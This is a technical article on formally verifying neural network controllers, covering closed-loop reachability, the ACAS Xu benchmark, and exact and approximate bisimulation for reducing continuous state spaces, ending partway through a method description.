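# Approximate equivalence and input restriction in verifying neural network controllers

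## Proving that a neural network controller is safe

A neural network controller is a trained network that controls a machine by taking in measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance to the next car, and returning an action, such as an acceleration. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate a conventional controller, and researchers have built them for cars, quadrotors, docking spacecraft and aircraft collision avoidance. Formally verifying a controller means proving that, from every starting state in a stated range, the machine never enters a dangerous state. This is difficult because the range is continuous, so it contains infinitely many states and nobody can check them one at a time.

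### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the *plant* and describe it by equations for how its state changes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version of a simple example, in which one car follows another. The plant is the pair of cars, and its state is six numbers: the position, velocity v and acceleration a of each car. Each car's acceleration responds with a lag to a commanded acceleration c, changing at the rate −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where the last term represents air drag.

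The *controller* is a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. Ten times a second, it takes as input the follower's speed, the gap, the difference between the two speeds and two settings (the desired speed and the desired time gap), and it returns the command c for the follower. The command changes the speed and the gap, which the network takes as input in the next round. The controller and plant running together form the *closed loop*. In round k, the network N computes the action uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁) from the previous state, and the plant P then produces the new state xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

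In the benchmark, the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, both cars travel at a little over 30 metres per second, and the lead car suddenly brakes. The follower is safe if, for the next five seconds, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The *reachable set* at a given moment contains every state the loop can be in at that moment from any permitted start. Proving the follower safe means proving that the reachable set contains no forbidden state throughout all 50 control steps.

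### Open-loop properties and closed-loop safety

Most tools for verifying neural networks do not model the plant. They check *open-loop properties*, which are conditions on a single run of the network, requiring that every input in a given region produces an output in a specified region. An example is "Whenever the gap is below 50 metres, the network commands full braking." *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls such checks step-wise and rates them the most mature part of the field. Only three of the methods in its comparison table analyse behaviour over many steps.

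A network can pass every such check and still cause a collision. Suppose the network just described closes on a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. On a dry road, full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. On ice, full braking slows it by only 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 100 metres and hits the lorry. The network is the same function on both roads, so no set of open-loop properties can distinguish the safe stop from the collision. An engineer who knows about the ice can work out a stricter rule, such as braking from 110 metres, but that derivation is already closed-loop reasoning.

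Even the timing of the control loop can change the result of verification. Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools proved that a network brings an inverted pendulum into its required range of angles within half a second, assuming the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool models the same network as acting continuously, and in that model a simulated run from one corner of the starting region misses the range.

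### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Researchers often test verification methods on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next states with known probabilities, and computed a score for every manoeuvre at every point of a large grid of states. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still held 600 million numbers across 120 million grid points and took up over 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics require a table smaller than 120 megabytes.

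Seven variables define a state:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle at which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. A measured state seldom falls exactly on the grid, so the system looks up the nearest grid point. This means the original table already worked on rounded inputs.

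Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores and cut the storage by a factor of 1000. In simulation the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, which they attributed to the network smoothing over artefacts of the grid. Verification researchers use the version from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time to lost separation. Each network takes the remaining five variables as input and returns five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, all of them ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Together the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

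The networks do not always give the same advisory as the tables they copy. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table has "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it has a turn. Julian and colleagues had earlier measured 90 to 94 per cent agreement on turns for a network of their own. The newer comparison used larger tables, with nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, so a change in the tables may explain part of the gap, but the disagreement is concentrated in the states where a wrong advisory matters most.

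Katz and colleagues proved several open-loop properties of these networks. For example, an intruder directly ahead never produces "clear of conflict" on any of the 42 networks they tested for this property. One network violated another property, which requires it to advise either weak left or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. For some input, it advises neither. These results don't establish whether aircraft that follow the advice stay apart, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. Three years later, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that collisions cannot happen, and closed-loop analysis has since found encounters that end in a collision.

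### From sampled states to sets of states

Earlier certification work had put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient, and it is easy to see why. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build a spike. The function

(h/w) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2 ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)]

climbs from zero at a to the height h at a + w, returns to zero at a + 2w, and is zero everywhere else. If the spike falls between two test points, every test comes out clean.

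Drawing conclusions about the points between tests requires a bound on how fast the output can change. One such bound is a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L · d. The spike has L = h/w, so a narrower spike has a larger constant. If a test shows that the output clears the danger threshold by a margin m, then every input within a distance m/L clears it too. But these neighbourhoods have to cover the whole region, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. A hundred points per axis comes to 10¹⁰ points for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and to 10²⁴ for a plant with 12 state variables. Katz and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier verifier that replaced the neighbourhood of an input with finitely many points, because its verdict relies on the assumption that those points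 correctly represent all the others.

Verifiers therefore track whole sets of states through the closed loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as one map g from each state to the next. Given a box of states, the program computes a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of g over the box. These limits form a new box that is certain to contain every possible next state, and the next step starts from that box.

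The program computes the limits by bounding each ReLU between straight lines. For example, a neuron whose summed input s lies between −1 and 1 outputs at least 0 and at most (s + 1)/2. Combining these lines across the layers gives a linear function that never exceeds the true output on the box, and its minimum there is easy to compute. If the resulting bound is too loose to decide the question, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the pieces, processing tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

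The box is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. If it doesn't overlap the forbidden states, the system is proved safe, but an overlap may be a false alarm. The excess can also grow at each step. Take a plant with x′ = x + u and a controller u = −x/2, starting from x between −1 and 1. The width of the true set halves at every step. A program that ignores the dependence of u on x adds the range of u, −½ to ½, to the range of x and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true set extends about 0.001 to either side of zero and the computed set about 58. Better tools keep track of the dependence with linear or polynomial expressions, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Marzari and colleagues identify this growth over the time horizon, together with the splitting needed to contain it, as the main limit of a representative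 method. Splitting adds a lot of computation, since halving every side of a box in 12 dimensions makes 4096 boxes.

### How hard the problem is

Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem, so better software won't remove it. The first question is whether a single run of a ReLU network can turn a permitted input into a forbidden output, where linear conditions define which inputs are permitted and which outputs are forbidden. If we fix whether each ReLU's sum is positive or negative, the network becomes a linear function and a standard linear program can answer the question quickly. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ such sign patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the question is NP-complete. A guessed pattern is quick to check, but a method that is fast on all networks would give a fast method for every problem in the large class NP, which few computer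 scientists think possible.

Schilling and Zimmermann write in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof, mainly in how to represent real numbers. Sälzer and Lange also extended the hardness result to networks with one layer and to simple specifications in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Their longer paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends it to networks made only of ReLUs.

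NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and in practice much of the search is unnecessary. When Katz and colleagues ran their program, fixing about a tenth of the ReLUs often determined the rest. Still, checking one property took a total of 394,517 seconds, about four and a half days, over 41 networks, and the program timed out on four more.

Verifying the closed loop is harder still. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network and plant, whether the loop ever reaches a given set of states. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, which is a program of numbered lines that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. Mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can tell in general whether such a program halts. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that reads the line number and both counters and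 outputs their next values. The plant only copies the network's output into the state. Running the loop therefore runs the program, and the loop reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program halts. The proof needs only six hidden layers, three inputs, three outputs and a single starting state.

The construction depends on loops that may run for ever. Tools avoid this by fixing a time horizon. Over a fixed number of steps, with a ReLU network and a piecewise linear plant, the reachable set is a finite union of polyhedra, so the question is decidable. Tools still resort to over-approximating the set because the number of polyhedra can multiply at every step.

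### Where closed-loop tools stand

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their programs every year on common hardware. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had five tools and 12 benchmarks. The 2026 edition kept the benchmarks and had four of the tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Some of its results:

| Benchmark | State variables | Outcome in 2026 |
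|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | All four tools prove safety, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | CORA proves it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach gets no verdict |
| Airplane | 12 | Three tools find a violation, each within 7 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | CORA proves it only after cutting the starting ranges to 40 per cent |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No tool proves it |

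The number of state variables is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps in ten seconds, and each step adds over-approximation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear safety condition, but accumulated over-approximation must also contribute. CORA's developers report that the simulated runs look stable while the computed reachable set "explodes", and JuliaReach finds a proof once the range of starting velocities is halved.

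The training method also greatly affects verification time. On a robot navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds for a network with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on whole sets of states. The suite also includes a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu, in which three of the four starting climb rates lead to a near mid-air collision if the pilot always picks the worst acceleration that the advisory allows.

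All these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the list of solved and unsolved cases barely changed between 2025 and 2026. The plants are also given as known equations. Marzari and colleagues complain that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. The competition's suite partly fills that gap, but it has no benchmarks for plants whose equations are uncertain. A proof about the model applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

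### Merging states and restricting inputs

Two ideas might reduce the continuum of states to something finite. The first is to merge what is equivalent. If two states of the cars lead to the same behaviour from now on, a verifier need only examine one of them. The same applies to two neurons that always give the same output, or two networks that compute the same function. The second is to restrict the controller's inputs. The designer divides the input space into cells, picks one representative point in each, and gives the network that point whenever the measurement falls in the cell, much as the ACAS Xu table did. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each one and record the outputs. But the plant remains continuous, and the verifier must still bound its reachable sets.

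Exact equivalence is rare when speeds and distances are real numbers. Gaps of 60.0 and 60.1 metres call for almost the same braking, and a verifier that treats them as equal makes a small error. Whether that error grows depends on the closed loop. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and the closed-loop map has Lipschitz constant L. After k steps the total error is at most ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). For L = 0.9 this never exceeds 10ε. For L = 1.1 the bound passes 1100ε within 50 steps, the length of the car-following benchmark, and by then a proof about the merged system may guarantee very little about the real one. The open question for both ideas is how much of a safety proof still holds when the equivalence behind it is only approximate.

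## Exact equivalence between states

Approximate merging is easier to judge when compared with the exact case, in which merging two states changes no property that a verifier could check. Computer scientists worked out the exact case for programs and circuits, and their definitions also apply to a controller and its plant.

### Transition systems and simulation

A *transition system* is a set of states, some of which are starting states, with a rule for which states can follow which. Each state has an *observation*, which is the facts about it that matter for the property being verified, such as whether the gap is below the safe distance. The car-following loop is a transition system with one transition per control step. If the network and the plant are both deterministic, every state has exactly one successor. A state can have several successors if there are disturbances or if the model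 leaves the choice of action open.

Suppose an engineer wants to replace a real system with a simpler abstract one. A *simulation* is a relation between the states of the two systems that meets three conditions. Related states have the same observation. The abstract system can match every real move, meaning that if a real state s can move to s′, then any abstract state related to s can move to some state related to s′. Finally, every real starting state is related to some abstract starting state.

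This is enough to show that the real system is safe if the abstract one is. The abstract system can match any real run move by move, so if a real run ends in a collision, an abstract run with the same observations does too. Therefore, if no abstract run ends in a collision, no real run does. A collision in the abstract system doesn't imply one in the real system, because the abstract system is an over-approximation and may have moves that no real state can make.

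### Bisimulation and the quotient

A *bisimulation* is a relation that works in both directions, so the real system must also be able to match every move of the abstraction. This extra condition matters for properties about what remains possible, such as "from every state the drone can reach, it can still get back to its base". An abstraction that only simulates the drone may contain a route home that the real drone lacks, so proving this property for the abstraction would not prove it for the drone. Logicians express such properties in branching-time temporal logic, which describes the tree of possible futures. Bisimulation preserves every property expressible in CTL*, a widely used branching-time logic (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Bisimulation Learning*). In a deterministic closed loop, the tree has a single branch, and two states are bisimilar exactly when they produce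 the same infinite sequence of observations.

A bisimulation can also relate states within one system, showing which ones a verifier may merge. The *quotient* has one state for each class of equivalent states, and class R has a transition to class Q if some state in R can move to some state in Q. If a grouping never merges states with different observations, its quotient simulates the original, so a safety proof on the quotient also holds for the original. If the grouping is also a bisimulation, a checker gets the same answer on both systems, including when the answer is "unsafe".

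*Partition refinement* finds the coarsest such grouping, the one with the fewest classes:

1. Group the states by observation.
2. Pick a class B and find its predecessors, which are all the states that can move into B.
3. Split every class that lies partly inside and partly outside the set of predecessors.
4. Repeat until no class B splits any other class or itself.

The procedure never separates two bisimilar states, because it splits a class only when one side can make a move that the other can't. A system with n states allows at most n − 1 splits, so the procedure always stops on a finite system. Hopcroft, and later Paige and Tarjan, found fast versions of it for this case. On an infinite system, the computer has to store each class as a formula. Finding the predecessors of a class then takes a lot of computation, and the splitting may never end.

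### Two maps on the unit interval

In one example system, the states are the numbers x in [0, 1), each step halves x, and the observation is whether x is at least 1/4. The initial classes are [1/4, 1) and [0, 1/4). Their quotient has a transition from [1/4, 1) to itself, since 0.6 moves to 0.3. It therefore contains a run that stays in [1/4, 1) forever, although every real run drops below 1/4 within two steps.

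Refinement removes this false run. The predecessors of [1/4, 1) are the states with x/2 ≥ 1/4, which form the interval [1/2, 1), so the upper class splits into [1/2, 1) and [1/4, 1/2). No class splits further, because every state in [1/2, 1) moves to [1/4, 1/2), every state in [1/4, 1/2) moves to [0, 1/4), and every state in [0, 1/4) stays in that interval. The quotient has three states and exactly represents a system with a continuum of states.

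Now let each step double the state and drop the whole-number part, so that x moves to 2x mod 1, and let the observation be whether x is below 1/2. In binary, the observation gives the first digit after the point, and each step deletes that digit and shifts the rest left. The first round of refinement splits the two halves into quarters, and after k rounds there are 2ᵏ⁺¹ intervals. Refinement never stops, because any two different numbers differ in some binary digit, and their observations differ when that digit reaches the front. Each state is therefore its own class in the exact quotient, which is no smaller than the original system.

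A map that shrinks distances is more likely to have a finite quotient, but shrinking doesn't guarantee one. The halving map on all the non-negative numbers has an infinite quotient, because each doubling of the range adds another class. For another example, suppose points in the plane move halfway to the origin at each step while turning by an irrational fraction of a full circle, and the observation is whether the point lies above the horizontal axis. Any two points in different directions eventually land on opposite sides of the axis, so the quotient has a separate class for every direction.

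The known positive results apply to restricted classes of systems. *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (2012) gives an algorithm that terminates for systems that switch between stable linear modes, inside a bounded region where trajectories spend only a finite time. *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2012) uses a measure of size that shrinks by a fixed factor ρ at each step. It builds the quotient in slices from the inside outwards, with each slice reaching 1/ρ times as far as the last. For the halving map, ρ is 1/2, and slices with edges at 1/4, 1/2 and 1 are exactly the three classes found above. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) identifies further classes of systems, with both continuous and discrete changes of state, that reduce to purely discrete ones without losing any temporal-logic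 property. There is no particular reason to expect a plant with a trained network in the loop to fall into any of these classes.

### Every action or one controller

So far each system has had a fixed rule of motion, but a plant without a controller allows a choice of actions. Equivalence between its states can be defined in two ways. Under the stricter definition, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces to work on reinforcement learning from the 1990s, two equivalent states must yield the same immediate reward and lead to the same class under every action (or, where outcomes are random, lead to each class with the same probability). Under the looser definition, they need to match only when each state is paired with the action that a given controller would take there.

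The two maps show how much these definitions can differ. Suppose a plant offers both as actions, "halve" and "double", and the observation is again whether x is at least 1/4. Halving once reveals whether x was at least 1/2, which is its first binary digit. Doubling enough times beforehand moves any later digit into first place. No two distinct states are therefore equivalent under every action, but under a controller that always halves, there are only three classes.

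If an engineer retrains that controller and it now always doubles, the three classes no longer work. The binary numbers 0.1, 0.11, 0.111 and so on fall below 1/4 after one, two, three and more steps, so each needs its own class and refinement never stops. An equivalence under every action depends only on the plant and survives retraining, but an equivalence under one controller must be recomputed for each new version of the network.

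The looser definition usually merges more states, but two states that are equivalent under every action may still have different futures if the network takes different actions in them. This happens in practice with symmetries.

### Symmetry

Moving two aircraft 100 kilometres east, without changing their headings or the distance between them, does not change how their encounter unfolds. Neither does rotating the whole scene by 30 degrees. States that differ only by such a shift or rotation are exactly equivalent under every action. Engineers find this kind of exact equivalence in real vehicles more often than any other.

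To use the symmetry, one describes the second aircraft from the position of the first. Let the aircraft have positions (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and headings θ₁ and θ₂. The six numbers reduce to three:

- distance ahead: (x₂ − x₁) cos θ₁ + (y₂ − y₁) sin θ₁
- distance to the left: −(x₂ − x₁) sin θ₁ + (y₂ − y₁) cos θ₁
- relative heading: θ₂ − θ₁

If one aircraft is at (0, 0) heading east and a second is at (3, 4) heading north, the second is 3 ahead of the first and 4 to its left, with a relative heading of 90 degrees. Rotating the scene by a quarter turn and shifting it can put the first at (10, 20) heading north and the second at (6, 23) heading west, but those three numbers stay the same. ACAS Xu already uses a relative description like this one, because the intruder's distance, angle and relative heading contain the same information.

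In *Exploiting symmetry for discrete-time reachability computations*, Maidens and Arcak (2018) applied this reduction to a pursuit game in which one vehicle tries to get the other within range of a forward-facing camera. The program computes the starting states from which the other vehicle can escape for ten steps. On a grid with 51 points per axis, reducing six coordinates to three cuts the number of points from about 17.6 billion to 132,651. Maidens and Arcak report a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. Symmetry reduces the number of dimensions, but the reduced space is still continuous and so still contains infinitely many states.

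Anything that ties the scene to a place or a direction can break the symmetry. A steady wind that carries both aircraft equally cancels out, because the formulas contain only differences in position. A wind that varies from one valley to the next doesn't cancel, and even a steady wind matters for a single drone that has to follow a line on the ground. Because of gravity, a tilted scene is not equivalent to the original. Walls are the most common cause of broken symmetry. A car ten metres from a wall is in a different situation from a car on an open field.

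Verifiers can keep part of the benefit when walls are present. In *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations*, Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019) computed the reachable set for one leg of an aircraft's route, stored it, and shifted and rotated it to fit other legs and other aircraft. This saved up to 66 per cent of the computation time. *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) describes a later tool that merges the legs themselves. It moves every leg of a planned route, along with the obstacles near it, into a common position, and combines legs that now coincide into one leg with all their obstacles. If the vehicle's reachable set misses every obstacle, the real route is safe because the merged route simulates it. If the proof fails for a merged leg, the tool splits that leg in two and tries again.

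On a 520-leg route for a quadrotor with a neural controller, merging legs using shifts alone left seven, and the proof took 5.3 minutes. Without merging, DryVR, the program that computed the reachable sets, took 55 minutes. Allowing rotations as well merged all 520 legs into one, but that leg had so many obstacles around it that SceneChecker had to split it six times, ending up with seven legs again after 8.1 minutes. The coarsest grouping is evidently not always the quickest to verify. The proofs also depend on the user supplying valid symmetries, because SceneChecker doesn't check them.

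The quadrotor's network takes the difference between the actual and the planned state as input, so shifting the scene changes nothing. But rotating the scene did not rotate the network's commands to match, so the closed loop lacked the plant's rotational symmetry. Sibai and colleagues fixed this by rotating each state into a standard orientation, running the network there, and rotating the command back. All states that differ only by a rotation now give the network the same input. This is input restriction without rounding error, but the proof holds only for the modified controller.

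### Learning a finite quotient

When no symmetry is known, a program can search for a finite quotient by guessing one and checking it. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) does this for deterministic systems whose states are tuples of integers. A *learner* fits a decision tree to a small sample of states, and the tree sorts states into classes by linear inequalities. A *verifier* then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints have a solution, to look for any state in the infinite state space that violates the equivalence. If the solver finds one, that state is added to the sample and the learner fits a new tree, using a bigger one if necessary. The quotient is proved correct once the solver shows that no such state exists.

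The equivalence ignores *stuttering*, meaning steps that don't change the class. For each class R with a next class Q, the learner must also supply a function from states to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, .... Every state in R must either move straight to Q or stay in R while the function's value falls. Since the value can't fall forever, every state in R eventually reaches Q. Under this rule, the halving map needs only two classes for the positive numbers, even without an upper limit. However, the quotient doesn't preserve the number of steps. It can be used to show that a car never gets too close, or that it eventually stops, but not that it stops within 50 control steps.

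One example is a program that takes two integers and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The learner found three classes: pairs that are already equal; unequal pairs of positive numbers, for which the program always finishes; and all remaining pairs, for which it runs forever. This took 0.6 seconds on average.

The 2025 version by Abate and colleagues allows states with several successors, up to a fixed number, so it handles branching-time properties. The table compares both versions with existing checkers, with a 500-second time limit.

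| System | Paper | States | Learned quotient | Existing checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock synchronisation, coarse time steps | 2024 | 2,500 | 0.7 s | 0.3 s at best |
| Clock synchronisation, fine time steps | 2024 | 250 million | 1.6 s | 193 s for safety; time-out for repeated synchronisation |
| Loop with random-looking choices, bounded variables | 2025 | 32,768 | 0.4 s (for unbounded variables) | 74 to 77 s |
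| Two robots avoiding a clash | 2025 | infinite | 0.5 s | 0.02 to 28 s, depending on checker and property |

The advantage is greatest when a system has very many states but few kinds of behaviour. The clocks are an example, because their state space grows as the time step gets finer while the quotient stays small. On the robots, one conventional checker was faster. The method also fails on some systems. It ran out of time on a concurrent program labelled P4 in two of the three comparisons that include it, and took 1.3 seconds in the other.

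Some systems have no finite quotient, so no algorithm can find one. Abate and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes down by one until it reaches zero, with observations "zero", "odd" and "even". A run from 5 alternates between "odd" and "even" for longer than a run from 3, so every number needs its own class.

None of these systems contains a neural network. If one did, the solver would also have to handle every ReLU and would face the NP-complete problem that Katz and colleagues described. The 2024 paper also leaves continuous states to future work. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the learner and verifier to continuous states, but the relation is approximate, with a tolerance for each cell.

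## Approximate equivalence between states

Two states of a real vehicle rarely produce identical observations forever unless a symmetry links them. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) required the observations to be close instead of identical. The observation of a state is then a list of numbers, such as the gap and the two speeds, with a distance defined between any two observations.

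### Approximate bisimulation

Fix a tolerance ε. A relation between the states of two systems is an *approximate bisimulation* with precision ε if every related pair of states s and t meets three conditions:

- The observations of s and t differ by at most ε.
- If s can move to s′ under some action, then t can move under the same action to a state related to s′.
- If t can move to t′ under some action, then s can move under the same action to a state related to t′.

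The systems are approximately bisimilar if every starting state of each system is also related to some starting state of the other. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary bisimulation.

Related states have observations within ε of each other and move to related states, so their observations stay within the same ε however long the systems run. This makes the definition useful, but also hard to satisfy. Under the halving map, two numbers that start within ε stay within ε, since each step halves the distance between them. Under the doubling map, 0.3 and 0.301 become 0.8 and 0.056 after eight steps, so no small tolerance relates them.

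Some systems with no finite exact quotient have a finite approximate model. One example is the system from the previous section whose points spiral toward the origin. If the observation is the point's position, a finite grid can model the system on any disc around the origin to any positive precision, because the distance between any two points halves at each step.

### Safety with a margin

Suppose a finite model is approximately bisimilar to the real closed loop with precision ε. To prove the loop safe, a verifier enlarges the unsafe set by adding every observation within ε of it, and checks that no run of the model enters the enlarged set. If a real run entered the unsafe set, the model would have a run that stayed within ε of the real run at every step, and the model's run would enter the enlarged set. This argument requires only that the model can match every run of the real system to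 within ε, so a one-way relation, an *approximate simulation*, is enough for safety.

In the car-following example, let the observation be the number of metres by which the gap exceeds the required safe distance, and let ε be 0.5 metres. There are three possible outcomes:

- The excess in the model always stays above 0.5 metres, so the real follower is safe.
- The excess in the model falls below −0.5 metres at some point, so the real follower breaks the safety rule.
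- The smallest excess lies in between, and the check gives no verdict.

A real follower that always has more than a metre to spare is certain to pass, but one that is safe by 30 centimetres may be impossible to prove safe at this precision.

Other properties need similar adjustments. Regions to avoid grow by ε, and regions to reach shrink by ε. Only properties that hold with some margin carry over. For example, "the follower's speed comes within 1 metre per second of the leader's" can carry over, but "the two speeds become exactly equal" can't, because its target is a single point and shrinking it leaves nothing to reach.

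### No unique classes

Closeness within a tolerance is not transitive, so it doesn't sort states into classes. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres, a gap of 60.0 metres is close to 60.1, and 60.1 is close to 60.2, but 60.0 is not close to 60.2. Merging all states connected by chains of close pairs would put gaps of 60 metres and 70 metres into the same class.

For exact bisimulation, partition refinement finds the single coarsest partition. With approximate equivalence, a designer could group the three gaps as {60.0, 60.1} and {60.2}, or as {60.0} and {60.1, 60.2}. Both groupings respect the tolerance, and neither is coarser than the other. (The same ambiguity arises when merging neurons that behave almost alike.) The designer therefore has to choose the size of the cells and the position of their boundaries, and this choice can decide whether a proof succeeds. If a cell straddles the edge of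 the unsafe set, all of its states count as unsafe, including the safe ones. Placing a cell boundary along that edge avoids this.

Tolerances also add up. If one model is within 0.1 of the real system and a second, simpler model is within 0.2 of the first, the second is only certain to be within 0.3 of the real system.

Small cells alone don't produce an approximate bisimulation, because two states in the same cell may move to cells far apart. It also depends on how the loop changes the distance between the two states.

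### How errors accumulate

Let F be the map that takes the closed loop from one state to the next, with Lipschitz constant L. The real state x moves to F(x). The model is in state z and moves to some z′ that differs from F(z) by at most η, for instance because the model rounds to a grid. Write e(k) for the distance between the real state and the model's state after k steps. By the triangle inequality, the distance from F(x) to z′ is at most the distance from F(x) to F(z) plus the distance from F(z) to z′. The first part is at most L · e(k) and the second at most η, which gives

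e(k+1) ≤ L · e(k) + η.

If the two start in the same state, applying this k times gives the bound from the first section, η(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). For L below 1, this bound never exceeds η/(1 − L). The table gives the bound for several loops.

| L | η | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1998 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | no bound |
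| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 11.6 | no bound |

With L = 0.5 and η = 0.1, an error of 0.2 becomes at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 after one step. The pairs of states within 0.2 of each other therefore form an approximate bisimulation with precision 0.2. If L is 1.1 instead and the one-step error η is ten times smaller, the bound after 50 steps is 58 times larger.

A finer grid can compensate, but only with far more cells. To keep the bound below 0.2 for 50 steps with L = 1.1, η has to be about 0.00017, some 580 times smaller than the 0.1 that is enough when L = 0.5. If η is proportional to the cell width, a system with six state variables needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many cells.

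The recursion's upper bound can be far too pessimistic if the measure of distance is poorly chosen. Take a loop with two variables in which p′ = 0.5p + 2q and q′ = 0.5q. Every trajectory converges to zero, but an error in q feeds into p, so a single step can more than double the ordinary distance between two states. If the distance instead weights errors in q ten times as heavily as errors in p, every step shrinks it by at least 30 per cent. The task is therefore to find a measure of distance that shrinks at every step of the loop.

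### Incremental stability

A system is *incrementally stable* if the distance between any two trajectories under the same inputs falls towards zero over time. Ordinary stability is about converging to one resting point. A boat rocking in a regular swell never comes to rest, but it is incrementally stable if it ends up in the same rocking motion however it started.

To prove this property, control engineers look for an *incremental Lyapunov function*, a function V(x, y) of two states that behaves like a distance and shrinks at each step to at most ρ times its previous value, for some fixed ρ < 1. If moving one of the states by η changes V by at most cη, then V obeys the same recursion as the error, with ρ in place of L. The error bound therefore levels off at cη/(1 − ρ), and a designer can maintain any desired precision indefinitely by making η small enough. Without this property, the recursion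 gives a guarantee only for a limited time, and the guarantee usually weakens quickly.

This assumption is demanding for vehicles. If two identical cars receive the same acceleration commands but one starts 1 metre per second faster, only a little air drag reduces the difference in speed, and after five seconds the cars are 5 metres further apart. The controller's feedback has to remove the difference. For a fixed network, the property therefore has to hold for the closed loop, in which the two cars receive different commands because their states differ.

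Some good controllers also separate nearby trajectories by design. A robot steered around a pillar must pass on the left or the right, so two starting points a centimetre apart can lead to paths on opposite sides. ACAS Xu is similarly discontinuous wherever a tiny change in the state switches the advisory from a left turn to a right turn. At that boundary, the closed-loop map has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a model has to include both successors and the proof has to cover both.

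### Finite symbolic models

Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, turned incremental stability into a recipe for building a finite model. They considered plants with a few modes of operation, where the controller selects a mode at regular intervals. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a sampling period and a precision ε.
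2. Lay a grid over the region of interest so that every state is within η of a grid point.
3. From each grid point, simulate the plant in each mode for one sampling period.
4. Add a transition to every grid point within η of the place where the simulation ends.

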